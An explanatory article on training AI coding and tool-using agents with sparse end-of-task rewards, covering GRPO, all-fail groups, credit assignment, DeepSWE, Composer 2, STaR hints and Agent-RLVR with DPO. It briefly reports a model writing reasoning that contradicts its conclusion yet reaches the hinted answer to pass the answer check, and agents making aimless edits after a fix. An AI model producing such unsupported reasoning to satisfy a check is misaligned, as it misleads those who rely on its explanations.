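# Sparse rewards and guidance in training AI agents on long tasks

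## Why a reward at the end of a long task teaches so little

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task in several steps, calling tools and reading the results before choosing its next action. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In software repair, web research and similar work, the score usually arrives once, after dozens or hundreds of actions, and is usually 0 or 1. Researchers call such a reward sparse because nearly every step and most attempts receive no reward. Much recent work tries to compensate with guidance, meaning extra information or supervision that the model has during training but not when deployed.

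### One attempt, one score

A bug in dask, a Python library for large computations, caused a division-by-zero error when a user saved an empty array in the Zarr storage format. In *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small open model tried to fix it. The model reproduced the error, read the shared function that writes the data, and changed a block size from zero to one. The example in the bug report now worked, but the shared function still tried to write empty blocks whenever other code called it directly. The patch passed 471 existing tests and one of the two tests specific to this bug. Because it failed the other, the model had a reward of 0 to learn from, the same reward it would have received for doing nothing.

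The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to each possible next action. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt, including everything the agent wrote, did and observed. In the same experiments, a nine-billion-parameter model's rollouts on software tasks averaged 83.7 turns, where a turn is one action and the environment's reply. The tests are the verifier, the automatic check that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

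Training on a verifier's scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the term. Training from human feedback had relied on a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. RLVR replaces this model with a deterministic check that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and no reward otherwise.

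*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the obvious way to reward partial progress, which is to make the reward equal to the fraction of tests that pass. In the dask case, a patch that leaves the bug half repaired would score 472 out of 473, and an empty patch would presumably score 471, since the older tests passed before the agent changed anything. A better measure of progress would have to be based on some knowledge of the bug.

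### How GRPO turns scores into an update

Most of the methods for training agents on such scores build on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath* and later applied it at larger scale to its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. Any algorithm of this family needs a baseline, because a reward of 1 means little until one knows what the model would usually have got. The older method, PPO, trains a separate network called a critic to predict that. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and compares each with the others:

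$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\hat{A}_i$ is its advantage, which measures how far the reward is above or below the baseline in units of the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an attempt with a negative one. The size of the change depends on the size of the advantage, and GRPO clips the change to limit how far a single batch can move the policy.

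If one of eight attempts at the dask bug passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The success then gets a normalized reward of $(1-0.125)/0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each failure gets $(0-0.125)/0.331 \approx -0.38$.

| Successes among eight attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
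| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

(Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation, which changes the second row to +2.47 and −0.35.)

Pu and colleagues point out that, in general, a lone success among $n$ attempts receives a weight of $\sqrt{n-1}$ and each failure $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$. With eight attempts, the seven failures together weigh as much as the one success, so a single transcript supplies half of what the group contributes to training. If that attempt passed by luck, the model is still trained to repeat what it did.

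The first row of the table matters most for long tasks. When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Researchers call this an all-fail group. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) stresses that the signal in such a group is exactly zero rather than weak. Raising the learning rate or waiting for the noise to average out therefore cannot recover it. Many implementations also penalize moving away from the starting model, and in an all-fail group only that penalty still affects the update. A group in which every attempt succeeds also has zero advantages, but its policy already does what the trainer wants.

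### Finding a first success

The discovery problem is that GRPO can't reinforce a success until the agent stumbles on one. Suppose a repair takes 100 correct steps and the agent gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. It then completes the task with probability $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. A group of eight attempts contains no success with probability $(1-0.006)^8 \approx 0.95$, so the agent learns nothing from about 19 groups in 20.

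Larger groups help, but less so when success is very rare. With success rate $p$ and group size $n$, the chance that a group mixes successes and failures is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.05$, this rises from 34% with eight attempts to 81% with 32, the group size Pu and colleagues used in their main experiments. At the worked example's success rate of 0.6%, all 32 attempts would still fail 83% of the time, and an even chance of at least one success would require about 117 attempts.

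By the same formula, raising the step accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the success rate on 100 steps from 0.6% to 37%, and all-fail groups nearly vanish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the general point that, past a fairly high step accuracy, small further gains greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. A little help during training can therefore be enough to get a usable signal from a task that gave none.

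Errors in a long task are not fully independent, and the evidence on how they depart from independence is mixed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a baseline with a constant failure rate, in which doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models over 23,392 episodes and found that average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones, then levelled off at around half on the longest. For most of the models, the initial drop was steeper than independent errors would predict, probably because an agent with a wrong hypothesis tends to stick to it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, collect figures consistent with this. In one coding agent built on GPT-4, 90.5% of file edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did so after an edit had already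 failed.

Agents also recover from errors, which the formula leaves out. Wang and colleagues use a toy model in which each clean step has a 3% chance of introducing an error and each step spent in error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of noticing and repairing the error, about 60% do. The parameters are invented, but the result suggests that what an agent does after a mistake may matter as much for long tasks as how rarely it makes one.

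It is still an open question whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. Ord has since concluded that it falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual curves of success against task length are not enough to answer the question, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a falling risk.

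That mixture can leave many groups of training attempts without a single success. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, so pass@8 is the share of tasks on which a group of eight would contain a success. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, ran Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on their collection of 1,170 long tasks and measured 29% at pass@1 and 40% at pass@8. If every task had been equally hard, a 29% success rate would have given a pass@8 of about 94%. The failures were instead concentrated on the same tasks, so on six tasks in ten a group of eight would have contained no success, despite the model's respectable average.

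Hou and colleagues found a sharper split among 3,200 software tasks. Their eight-billion-parameter starting model solved 99.4% of 342 easy tasks, 0.5% of 1,087 medium tasks and 0.2% of 1,771 hard tasks. On those averages, a first pass with eight attempts per task would produce a mix of successes and failures on fewer than 90 tasks, because the model would usually succeed on every attempt at an easy task and fail on every attempt at the others. GRPO still raised the solve rate to 10.9% on the medium tasks and 6.4% on the hard ones, so even a few tasks with mixed outcomes are useful, but it left more than 90% of the hard tasks unsolved.

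The size of the discovery problem therefore depends on how capable the model is before training. Pu and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model without guidance and raised its score from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses unit tests to check solutions to 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. The model could solve almost a third of the benchmark before this training.

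### Which actions deserve the credit

Suppose the eighth attempt at the dask bug does pass. Working out which of the agent's actions caused the success is the credit-assignment problem, and GRPO does not address it. Every token the agent wrote gets the same +2.65, including the search that found the shared function, the guard against empty blocks that fixed the bug, and any pointless detour through the documentation or careless command that happened to do no damage. In the seven failures every token gets −0.38, including those of the near-miss that reproduced the error and opened the right file. Hu and colleagues note that a near-miss is treated the same as an attempt that made no progress.

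Even a perfect observer might struggle to give one turn a single grade. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to remove a song from every playlist. The agent had already seen the song on two playlists. It stored only one playlist per song and deleted the song from that one. The deletion was progress, but the same turn discarded the record of the other playlist, which the agent needed to finish the task.

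Over enough attempts, GRPO favors good actions on balance, because they turn up more often in successes than in failures, while a harmless detour comes out roughly even. But long tasks need many attempts, because the credit each action gets also reflects the luck of every other action in the same transcript, and long transcripts contain more luck. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, at one point puts the signal for each action at roughly a hundred times worse over 100 turns than in a single answer. Elsewhere it makes the safer claim that no universal multiplier follows from length alone, because the noise also depends on how the actions and the baseline vary together.

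In many tasks, a few decisions determine the outcome, such as which function to repair, and most of the other turns are routine. If every token gets an equal share of the credit, most of the update goes to the routine turns. Zhang also reports experiments in which agents trained with only an end-of-task score drifted into repetitive, safe behaviour. This can happen when the reward does not distinguish useful actions from redundant ones.

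A critic could assign credit turn by turn by predicting the chance of success after each action. But it would have to reduce a transcript of many thousands of tokens to one reliable number, and the difficulty of training such a network is much of the reason developers adopted GRPO.

### Why agents are harder to train than models that answer maths questions

RLVR had its early successes in mathematics, where the reward is just as sparse: a model writes a long solution and a program compares the final answer with the answer key. Both problems are worse for agents, most obviously because their attempts are longer. According to Zhang, a solution to a problem from the MATH benchmark takes one turn and 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and a hard competition problem can take 30,000 tokens. An attempt at a software task takes from 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

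Attempts are also slow because the model has to wait for its environment to respond. On Hu and colleagues' tasks, a Gemini 3.6 Flash rollout takes a median of 12.4 minutes. Pu and colleagues ran groups of 32 attempts on each of 90 tasks, or 2,880 attempts per model update, each with up to 50 turns in a live software environment. They halved the group size when they moved to software repair because episodes there take far more resources. Sampling more attempts is the simplest answer to the discovery problem, but it takes the most resources on the tasks that need it most. Infrastructure failures can also make the reward wrong. If a server kills an attempt because another attempt used up the memory, a binary reward records a failure by the agent. Pu and colleagues had to detect such cases and remove them before scoring.

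Much of an agent's transcript is text the model did not write, such as file contents, error messages and search results. Training must leave those tokens out of the update, since the model should learn to respond to error messages, not write them. These observations show only part of the environment, which makes it harder to tell which actions were mistakes. For example, opening the wrong file may have been sensible given what the agent had seen.

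Intermediate steps are also harder to check in agent tasks than in maths. A teacher can mark a line of algebra right or wrong on its own, but the quality of a search query depends on what it returns. With a maths solution, a trainer can also cut the text anywhere, let the model continue from that point several times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. This gives a fair estimate of how promising the partial solution was. Doing the same with an agent requires restoring the files, the running programs and whatever else the earlier actions changed. A container snapshot can do this for a code repository, but a trainer can't restore a live website.

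### Learning from one's own attempts or from someone else's

Because the policy's own attempts provide so little signal, the natural remedy is to add attempts from elsewhere, but this has a drawback. Training is on-policy when the attempts come from the current model working in its normal context, and off-policy when they come from any other source, such as an older version of the model, a stronger model, a human expert, or the same model shown the answer.

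Off-policy attempts can show the policy successes it would never have found. But an expert's transcript demonstrates only how to continue from situations the expert reached. The trained agent will reach different ones, mostly through its own mistakes, and the transcript has no examples of how to recover from them. Over 80 turns, the agent's path can drift far from the expert's. *Guide, Then Let Go* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model which imitates expert transcripts token by token tends to memorise the expert's particular habits, and that the gains carry over poorly to new tasks.

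Training on attempts from even a slightly outdated policy may hurt performance. Pu and colleagues split each batch of attempts into two updates, so the second update learned from attempts made by a policy one step out of date. This lowered performance by 17.4 percentage points on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated everyday apps. They ran each variant only once, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

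Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher. It is off-policy if the student copies transcripts that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher only supplies the probability it would have given each token. The update raises a token's probability if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and lowers it if the teacher gave it a lower one. This provides a signal at every token even when all eight attempts fail. The teacher and student can be the same model, as long as the teacher's context contains privileged information, which is a reference solution, a test log, or anything else available to the guided attempt or the teacher but not to the deployed agent.

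### Where help can enter

Guidance can enter training at four places, one of which is the context. The trainer adds a hint to the context, such as the name of the function that contains the bug, and the model then attempts the task itself. A hint can, with little effort, turn a group of attempts that all fail into one where some succeed. But the model had read the hint when it succeeded, and the deployed agent will not have one.

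Help can also change where the agent starts. If an expert carries out the first half of the 100-step repair, the agent has only 50 steps left. With a 0.95 chance of getting each step right, it succeeds about 7.7% of the time, and nearly half of all groups of eight attempts contain a success. It is an open question whether an agent that has learned to finish from the middle can reach the middle on its own.

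A third place to add guidance is the training target, the tokens or probabilities that the update pushes the policy towards. The coarsest way is to copy an expert's whole transcript, and the finest is to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. Hou and colleagues use a method between these two. A stronger model picks a point in a failed attempt and writes a few short continuations from there. The weaker model then tries to finish the task from each one, and is trained to imitate only the continuations that led to success.

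The last place to add guidance is the reward itself. Hu and colleagues build tasks whose correct intermediate states they know in advance, and give up to 0.25 for partial progress on top of 1 for success. Eight failures that got to different depths then receive different rewards, so GRPO again has differences to learn from. A failed attempt can never score as high as a successful one, but the policy now learns to make progress as the scorer measures it, as well as to pass the tests.

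## DeepSWE: training on the final test result alone

An agent can improve a great deal without such help. In July 2025 the cloud company Together AI and the open-source team Agentica released DeepSWE-Preview, a coding agent whose only reward came from the tests at the end of each task. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports that the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% in about 200 training steps.

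### The training run

The developers started with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of real software problems, each with a runnable copy of the project and its tests. They excluded tasks from any project that also appears in SWE-bench Verified. The agent could run shell commands, search the code, edit files and declare the task finished.

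The reward was 1 if the patch passed every test in a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The selection included tests that had passed before the agent changed the code, so a patch that fixed the bug but made one of those tests fail also received 0.

Each step made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, with 512 software environments running in parallel. Over 200 steps, that amounts to about 102,000 attempts. The run took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or roughly 9,200 GPU-hours. The environments, together with those from parallel experiments, overloaded and crashed the software that managed them, so the team had to spread them over a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores.

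### Changes to GRPO

The developers call their algorithm GRPO++, and most of its parts come from earlier work. It compares each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts in its group, and it no longer divides by the standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

When one of eight attempts succeeds, the success now has an advantage of 1 and each failure has −1/7. When four succeed, each success has +0.57 and each failure −0.57. A lone success therefore counts 1.75 times as much as a success on a task that half the attempts solve, compared with 2.65 times under the original formula. When all eight fail, every advantage is still zero.

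GRPO++ also drops the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it raises the upper clipping limit so that an unlikely token can gain more probability in one update. Plain GRPO divides each attempt's loss by that attempt's length, which reduces the penalty on each token of a long failure and tends to make wrong answers longer. GRPO++ instead divides every attempt's loss by the same constant. The developers left out the entropy bonus, which is commonly used to encourage exploration by rewarding randomness in the model's choices. They found that it made the randomness grow exponentially until training collapsed.

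DeepSWE's own main addition, compact filtering, excludes from the update any attempt that hits the limit on context, steps or time. An agent can fix a bug in its first ten steps and then keep patching random files without noticing that it has finished. If the tests still pass, an ordinary update reinforces the aimless editing along with the fix. With compact filtering, an attempt can earn credit only if the agent ends it deliberately, which gives the agent a reason to test its patch before submitting. In a comparison on a smaller 14-billion-parameter model, the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

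It is hard to tell how much the other changes contributed, because the developers report no comparison of GRPO++ with plain GRPO on software tasks. They did compare the two on FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation game, where GRPO++ learned faster.

### What the agent learned

The final agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task, averaged over 16 runs. In the training curve that shows the rise from 23%, a task counts as solved only if the agent submitted its patch, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish in time. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same change in another agent, which ended many more of its attempts with a submit command as training went on.

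DeepSWE's behavior changed too. It looked for existing tests that its patch might break and wrote scripts to try edge cases. It used about 2,000 tokens of thinking to locate a bug and 100 to 200 for routine steps such as running a script. These are the developers' anecdotes, but they suggest that an agent can learn where to put its effort even when the reward gives every action equal credit.

DeepSWE's headline score of 59% relies on extra computation at test time. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and a selection procedure picked one patch. The procedure combined a model trained to tell correct patches from incorrect ones with a second model that wrote and ran new tests. A perfect selector would have scored 71.0%, the share of tasks on which at least one of the 16 patches was correct. With eight attempts, the procedure reached 57.9%. Together AI describes DeepSWE as the best open-weight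 coding agent of its time, but this holds only with selection. Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model running with different tools, did better on a single attempt, scoring 46.6%.

By late 2026 all these scores are far below the state of the art. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). (That document also uses an unrelated benchmark called DeepSWE.) OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, had stopped reporting scores on it in February. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from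 memory. A model that scores 96% fails only 20 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 60 of the flawed ones.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation five months later (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). The retraction, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed an audit that estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Scores of 30% to 50% from small open models are still useful for comparing training methods, ideally ones applied to the same starting model, but they don't show what the best agents can do.

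### Why the final reward was enough

A model that starts at 23% succeeds often enough for GRPO to work. If every task were equally hard for it, 88% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. The true share was lower, because successes cluster on the easier tasks, but the model could evidently solve many tasks some of the time.

The developers' failed experiments support this explanation. They tried the same kind of training on two other task collections, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, and saw limited improvement, often with a high share of all-fail groups. They say R2E-Gym's tasks had a good spread of difficulty, which let the agent move on to harder problems as it improved. They give no figures for these runs, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

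The other two collections are still useful for imitation training. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues used their 2,438 tasks to fine-tune agents and report gains of up to 19 percentage points. In Together AI's comparison, SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model fine-tuned on successful transcripts from SWE-smith tasks, scores 40.2%, two points below DeepSWE. The two agents used different tools, so the gap is little evidence that a model learns better without an expert's transcripts. DeepSWE does show that a model of this size can be trained without them.

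### Keeping the reward within reach

A trainer who relies on the final reward needs tasks that the current model sometimes solves. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out how many attempts it takes, on average, to see at least one success and one failure on a task with success rate $p$. The first attempt succeeds with probability $p$, after which the wait for a failure averages $1/(1-p)$ attempts. It fails with probability $1-p$, after which the wait for a success averages $1/p$. Together:

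$$\mathbb{E}[N] = 1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

A task that the model solves half the time needs three attempts on average to produce both a success and a failure. At a success rate of 10% it needs about ten, and at 1% about 100. Very easy tasks need as many attempts as very hard ones, so tasks of medium difficulty give the most signal for the computing time.

Trainers can choose tasks by estimating their difficulty beforehand, or they can filter them during training. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for reasoning models, introduced a widely used filter called dynamic sampling. It discards every group in which all attempts have the same score and draws more tasks until the batch is full, so each update uses the same number of informative groups. With this filter, the DAPO system reached the same performance in fewer updates, though each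 update required more sampling.

Later results differ on how much this helps. In the experiments of *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which dynamic sampling held back further improvement. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds a possible cause in how the filter treats failures. On a hard task, most failures are in groups where every attempt fails, so they have no effect on the model. Once the filter removes those groups, every remaining failure has a negative advantage. With groups of eight and a success rate of 5%, a given failure has a 30% chance of sharing its group with a success, so filtering makes the average push against a failure about 3.3 times as strong, while the average push towards a success hardly changes. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the failures it has seen more than to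 repeat its rare successes. This may overstate the imbalance, since the advantages within each remaining group still add up to zero and the filter also leaves fewer failures in the batch.

Improving the model before reinforcement learning begins can also bring tasks within its ability. In rejection fine-tuning, the trainer collects many attempts, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the rest. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* used this method first, mainly to teach the model to interact correctly with its environment. After more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent reached 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-smith* (2025) used rejection fine-tuning as its main training method.

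Warm starts don't always help. The DeepSWE team fine-tuned four versions of Qwen3-32B on transcripts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. None improved during the 100 iterations of reinforcement learning that followed, and the developers do not explain why. Imitation may have left the model with too little variety in its attempts, but nobody has tested that on these models. A warm start from a stronger model's transcripts is also a form of guidance, so it weakens any claim that the final reward alone produced the agent's skill.

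### Composer 2: the same approach in a commercial product

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Composer 2 model in a similar way on a much larger scale. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the starting model was Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token. Cursor continued its pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code, then briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, versions that predicted code better after this stage also earned more reward in reinforcement learning, so the extra pretraining partly served as a warm start.

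During reinforcement learning, Cursor ran groups of attempts in copies of its own product, with the same tools that users' agents have. It never trained on the same task twice. In later stages it sampled harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by simple signs such as how many turns and thinking tokens an attempt used.

The reward covered more than correct code. Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. When the model began to put long passages of reasoning into code comments, or to do everything through the terminal, the team could add a reward to correct it. A further penalty grew with the effort $x$, a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns:

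$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

The constants $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. Each extra unit of effort adds $(1+kx)^{-q}$ to the penalty, an amount that shrinks as the attempt gets longer. With $q = 0.5$, for example, a unit of effort at $kx = 99$ adds a tenth of what the first unit added. The penalty therefore creates a stronger incentive to finish an easy request quickly than to cut short a long repair.

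These additions shape how the agent works but don't bring it closer to a first success on a task it can't solve. They do create small differences in reward within groups where every attempt is equally correct or equally wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn these into large advantages, so Cursor, like the DeepSWE team, left that step out. The two teams differed on other details. Cursor kept a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and in small trials it saw no benefit from excluding attempts that ran out of context.

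Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, against 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, it scored 61.7%, against 47.3% for Kimi K2.5. These gains combine the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and CursorBench closely resembles the work Cursor trained the model to do. Cursor added corrections to single steps in Composer 2.5.

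### The tasks left behind

As Cursor trained its model, both the average score and the best score across several attempts rose on held-out tasks, so the model was solving problems that repeated sampling had previously missed. A task that is too hard at the start can therefore come within reach later, provided the trainer returns to it. These results are evidence against the view of some researchers that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts, which would mean that an agent trained on the final reward never gets far beyond its starting range.

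Dynamic sampling allows for that, since a discarded task can come up again. Selecting tasks in advance removes the hardest ones for good, and in a run that uses each task once, a task whose attempts all fail does not come up again. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives less time to tasks with very high or very low success rates. These are sensible ways to use a fixed budget, but they direct training away from what the model is worst at. Hard tasks made up more than half of Hou and colleagues' collection, and a filter would discard at least 98 of every 100 groups of eight attempts on them.

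## Agent-RLVR: hints for a coding agent that has failed

When an agent fails a task, a trainer can make the task temporarily easier instead of dropping it. In June 2025, Da, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, published *Agent-RLVR*, a way of doing this with written hints. They had a coding agent try to fix a bug, then ran the tests. After each failure, a stronger model wrote a hint and the agent tried again with it. The researchers then trained the agent on the attempts that passed, as though it had seen only the original bug report.

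### STaR: showing a model the answer

The idea has a precursor in question answering. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a six-billion-parameter model write a step-by-step explanation and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the explanations that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. The model stopped improving when it could solve no new questions, because it learned nothing from the ones it failed.

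To get past this point, they put the correct answer in the prompt for each failed question and asked the model to explain it. They then removed the answer from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the explanation as if the model had written it unaided. This raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from less than 1% to 32% after one round. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Explanations written from the answer made up only 0.5% of that dataset, so the hint rarely produced anything to train on.

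Showing a model the answer can also produce explanations that don't support that answer. One question asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. In a version of the experiment that left some hints in the training prompts, the model argued that people wait for flights at an airport, then concluded that the answer was a train station. That was the hinted answer, so the explanation would pass a check of the final answer.

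A coding agent can't pass so easily, because it still has to write a working patch. But the tests don't check its reasoning, which the agent also learns to reproduce.

### From a failed attempt to a hint

Da and colleagues used 817 tasks from 27 Python projects, none of which appear in the SWE-bench test set. They took 593 tasks from SWE-Gym and say they collected another 219 themselves, which leaves five unexplained.

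The main agent was Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. It used a simplified version of Agentless, a widely used framework for software repair. The model first finds the code it needs to change (localization), then writes the patch (repair). The full framework also generates tests and uses them to choose among several patches, but the researchers removed this to save computation. Each attempt therefore has only two stages, so the results are weak evidence about longer tasks, where dozens of turns make credit assignment hard.

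When an attempt failed the tests or produced no patch, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the bug report, the error trace from the failed attempt and the reference patch (a known correct fix). Claude then wrote a three-part hint. The examples here are invented and use the dask bug in which saving an empty array caused a division by zero.

| Type of hint | Purpose | Invented example |
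|---|---|---|
| Plan | Suggests steps, or points to the crux of the problem | "Treat an array with no elements as valid input. Skip the writing step when there is nothing to write, instead of changing the block size." |
| Environment feedback | Explains what went wrong in the last attempt | "Your patch fixed the reported example, but a test that calls the writing function directly still fails on an empty block." |
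| Environment interaction | Gives the location of the code to change | "`dask/array/core.py`, in the function that writes each block to storage." |

The plan and the feedback were to be one or two sentences each, and the location just a file path, usually with a line number or function name. The hint does not include the patch itself but can reveal much of it, since the teacher has read the patch. The location alone nearly completes the first of the agent's two steps. Siegel and Hendryx, in Scale AI's own account of the work, describe the benefit as shrinking a vast search space to a manageable one. They also note that the student learns while the teacher stays fixed.

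The agent then restarted the task with the hint in its prompt, along with instructions to use the hint as guidance but to explain its thinking "as if you did not have access to the hint".

### Direct preference optimization

The researchers sampled 16 attempts per task, both with and without hints. They paired each passing attempt with an unhinted failure on the same task, which gave 4,093 pairs. They first fine-tuned the model on a sample of about 20% of the passing attempts, leaving out the hinted ones. They then trained it on all the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

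*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO for learning from human preferences. DPO adjusts the policy directly to favour the better answer in each pair, instead of training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it. Agent-RLVR uses the tests to determine which attempt is better.

For a task description $x$, a passing attempt $y_w$ and a failing attempt $y_l$, the loss is

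$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO begins. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely an attempt has become since then. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the loss falls as the passing attempt gains probability relative to the failing one. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method holds the policy near the reference model.

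At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the passing attempt by 10 and lowers that of the failing one by 10, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 2 and the loss drops to about 0.13. The pair's weight in the update also falls, from 0.5 to 0.12, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a model degenerate.

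The formula comes from the standard objective of earning a high reward without moving far from the reference model. The policy that best meets this objective gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

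Calculating the rescaling term $Z(x)$ would take far too much computation, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

The agent wrote the hinted success and the unhinted failure in response to different prompts. Agent-RLVR stores both under the original task description, which makes the subtraction valid and also teaches the model to succeed without the hint. Unlike the later method Guide, it does not correct for the fact that the agent would have been less likely to write the successful attempt without the hint.

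Like GRPO, DPO gets no training signal from a task on which every attempt fails, unless a hint leads to a successful attempt, and it does not identify which actions mattered. Its advantage is simplicity, since the researchers could collect and test all the attempts before training began. Training the largest model then took ten hours on 32 GPUs.

### How much of the gain came from hints

Agent-RLVR raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 9.4% to 22.4%. Two smaller models from the same family improved by similar amounts, from 6.8% to 18.0% and from 8.8% to 21.6%. Comparisons on the largest model suggest that most of its gain did not depend on hints.

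| Training of Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | Solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuning with hinted attempts included | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO, no hinted attempts | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning on unhinted successes only | 20.8% |
| Agent-RLVR: fine-tuning, then DPO with hinted attempts | 22.4% |

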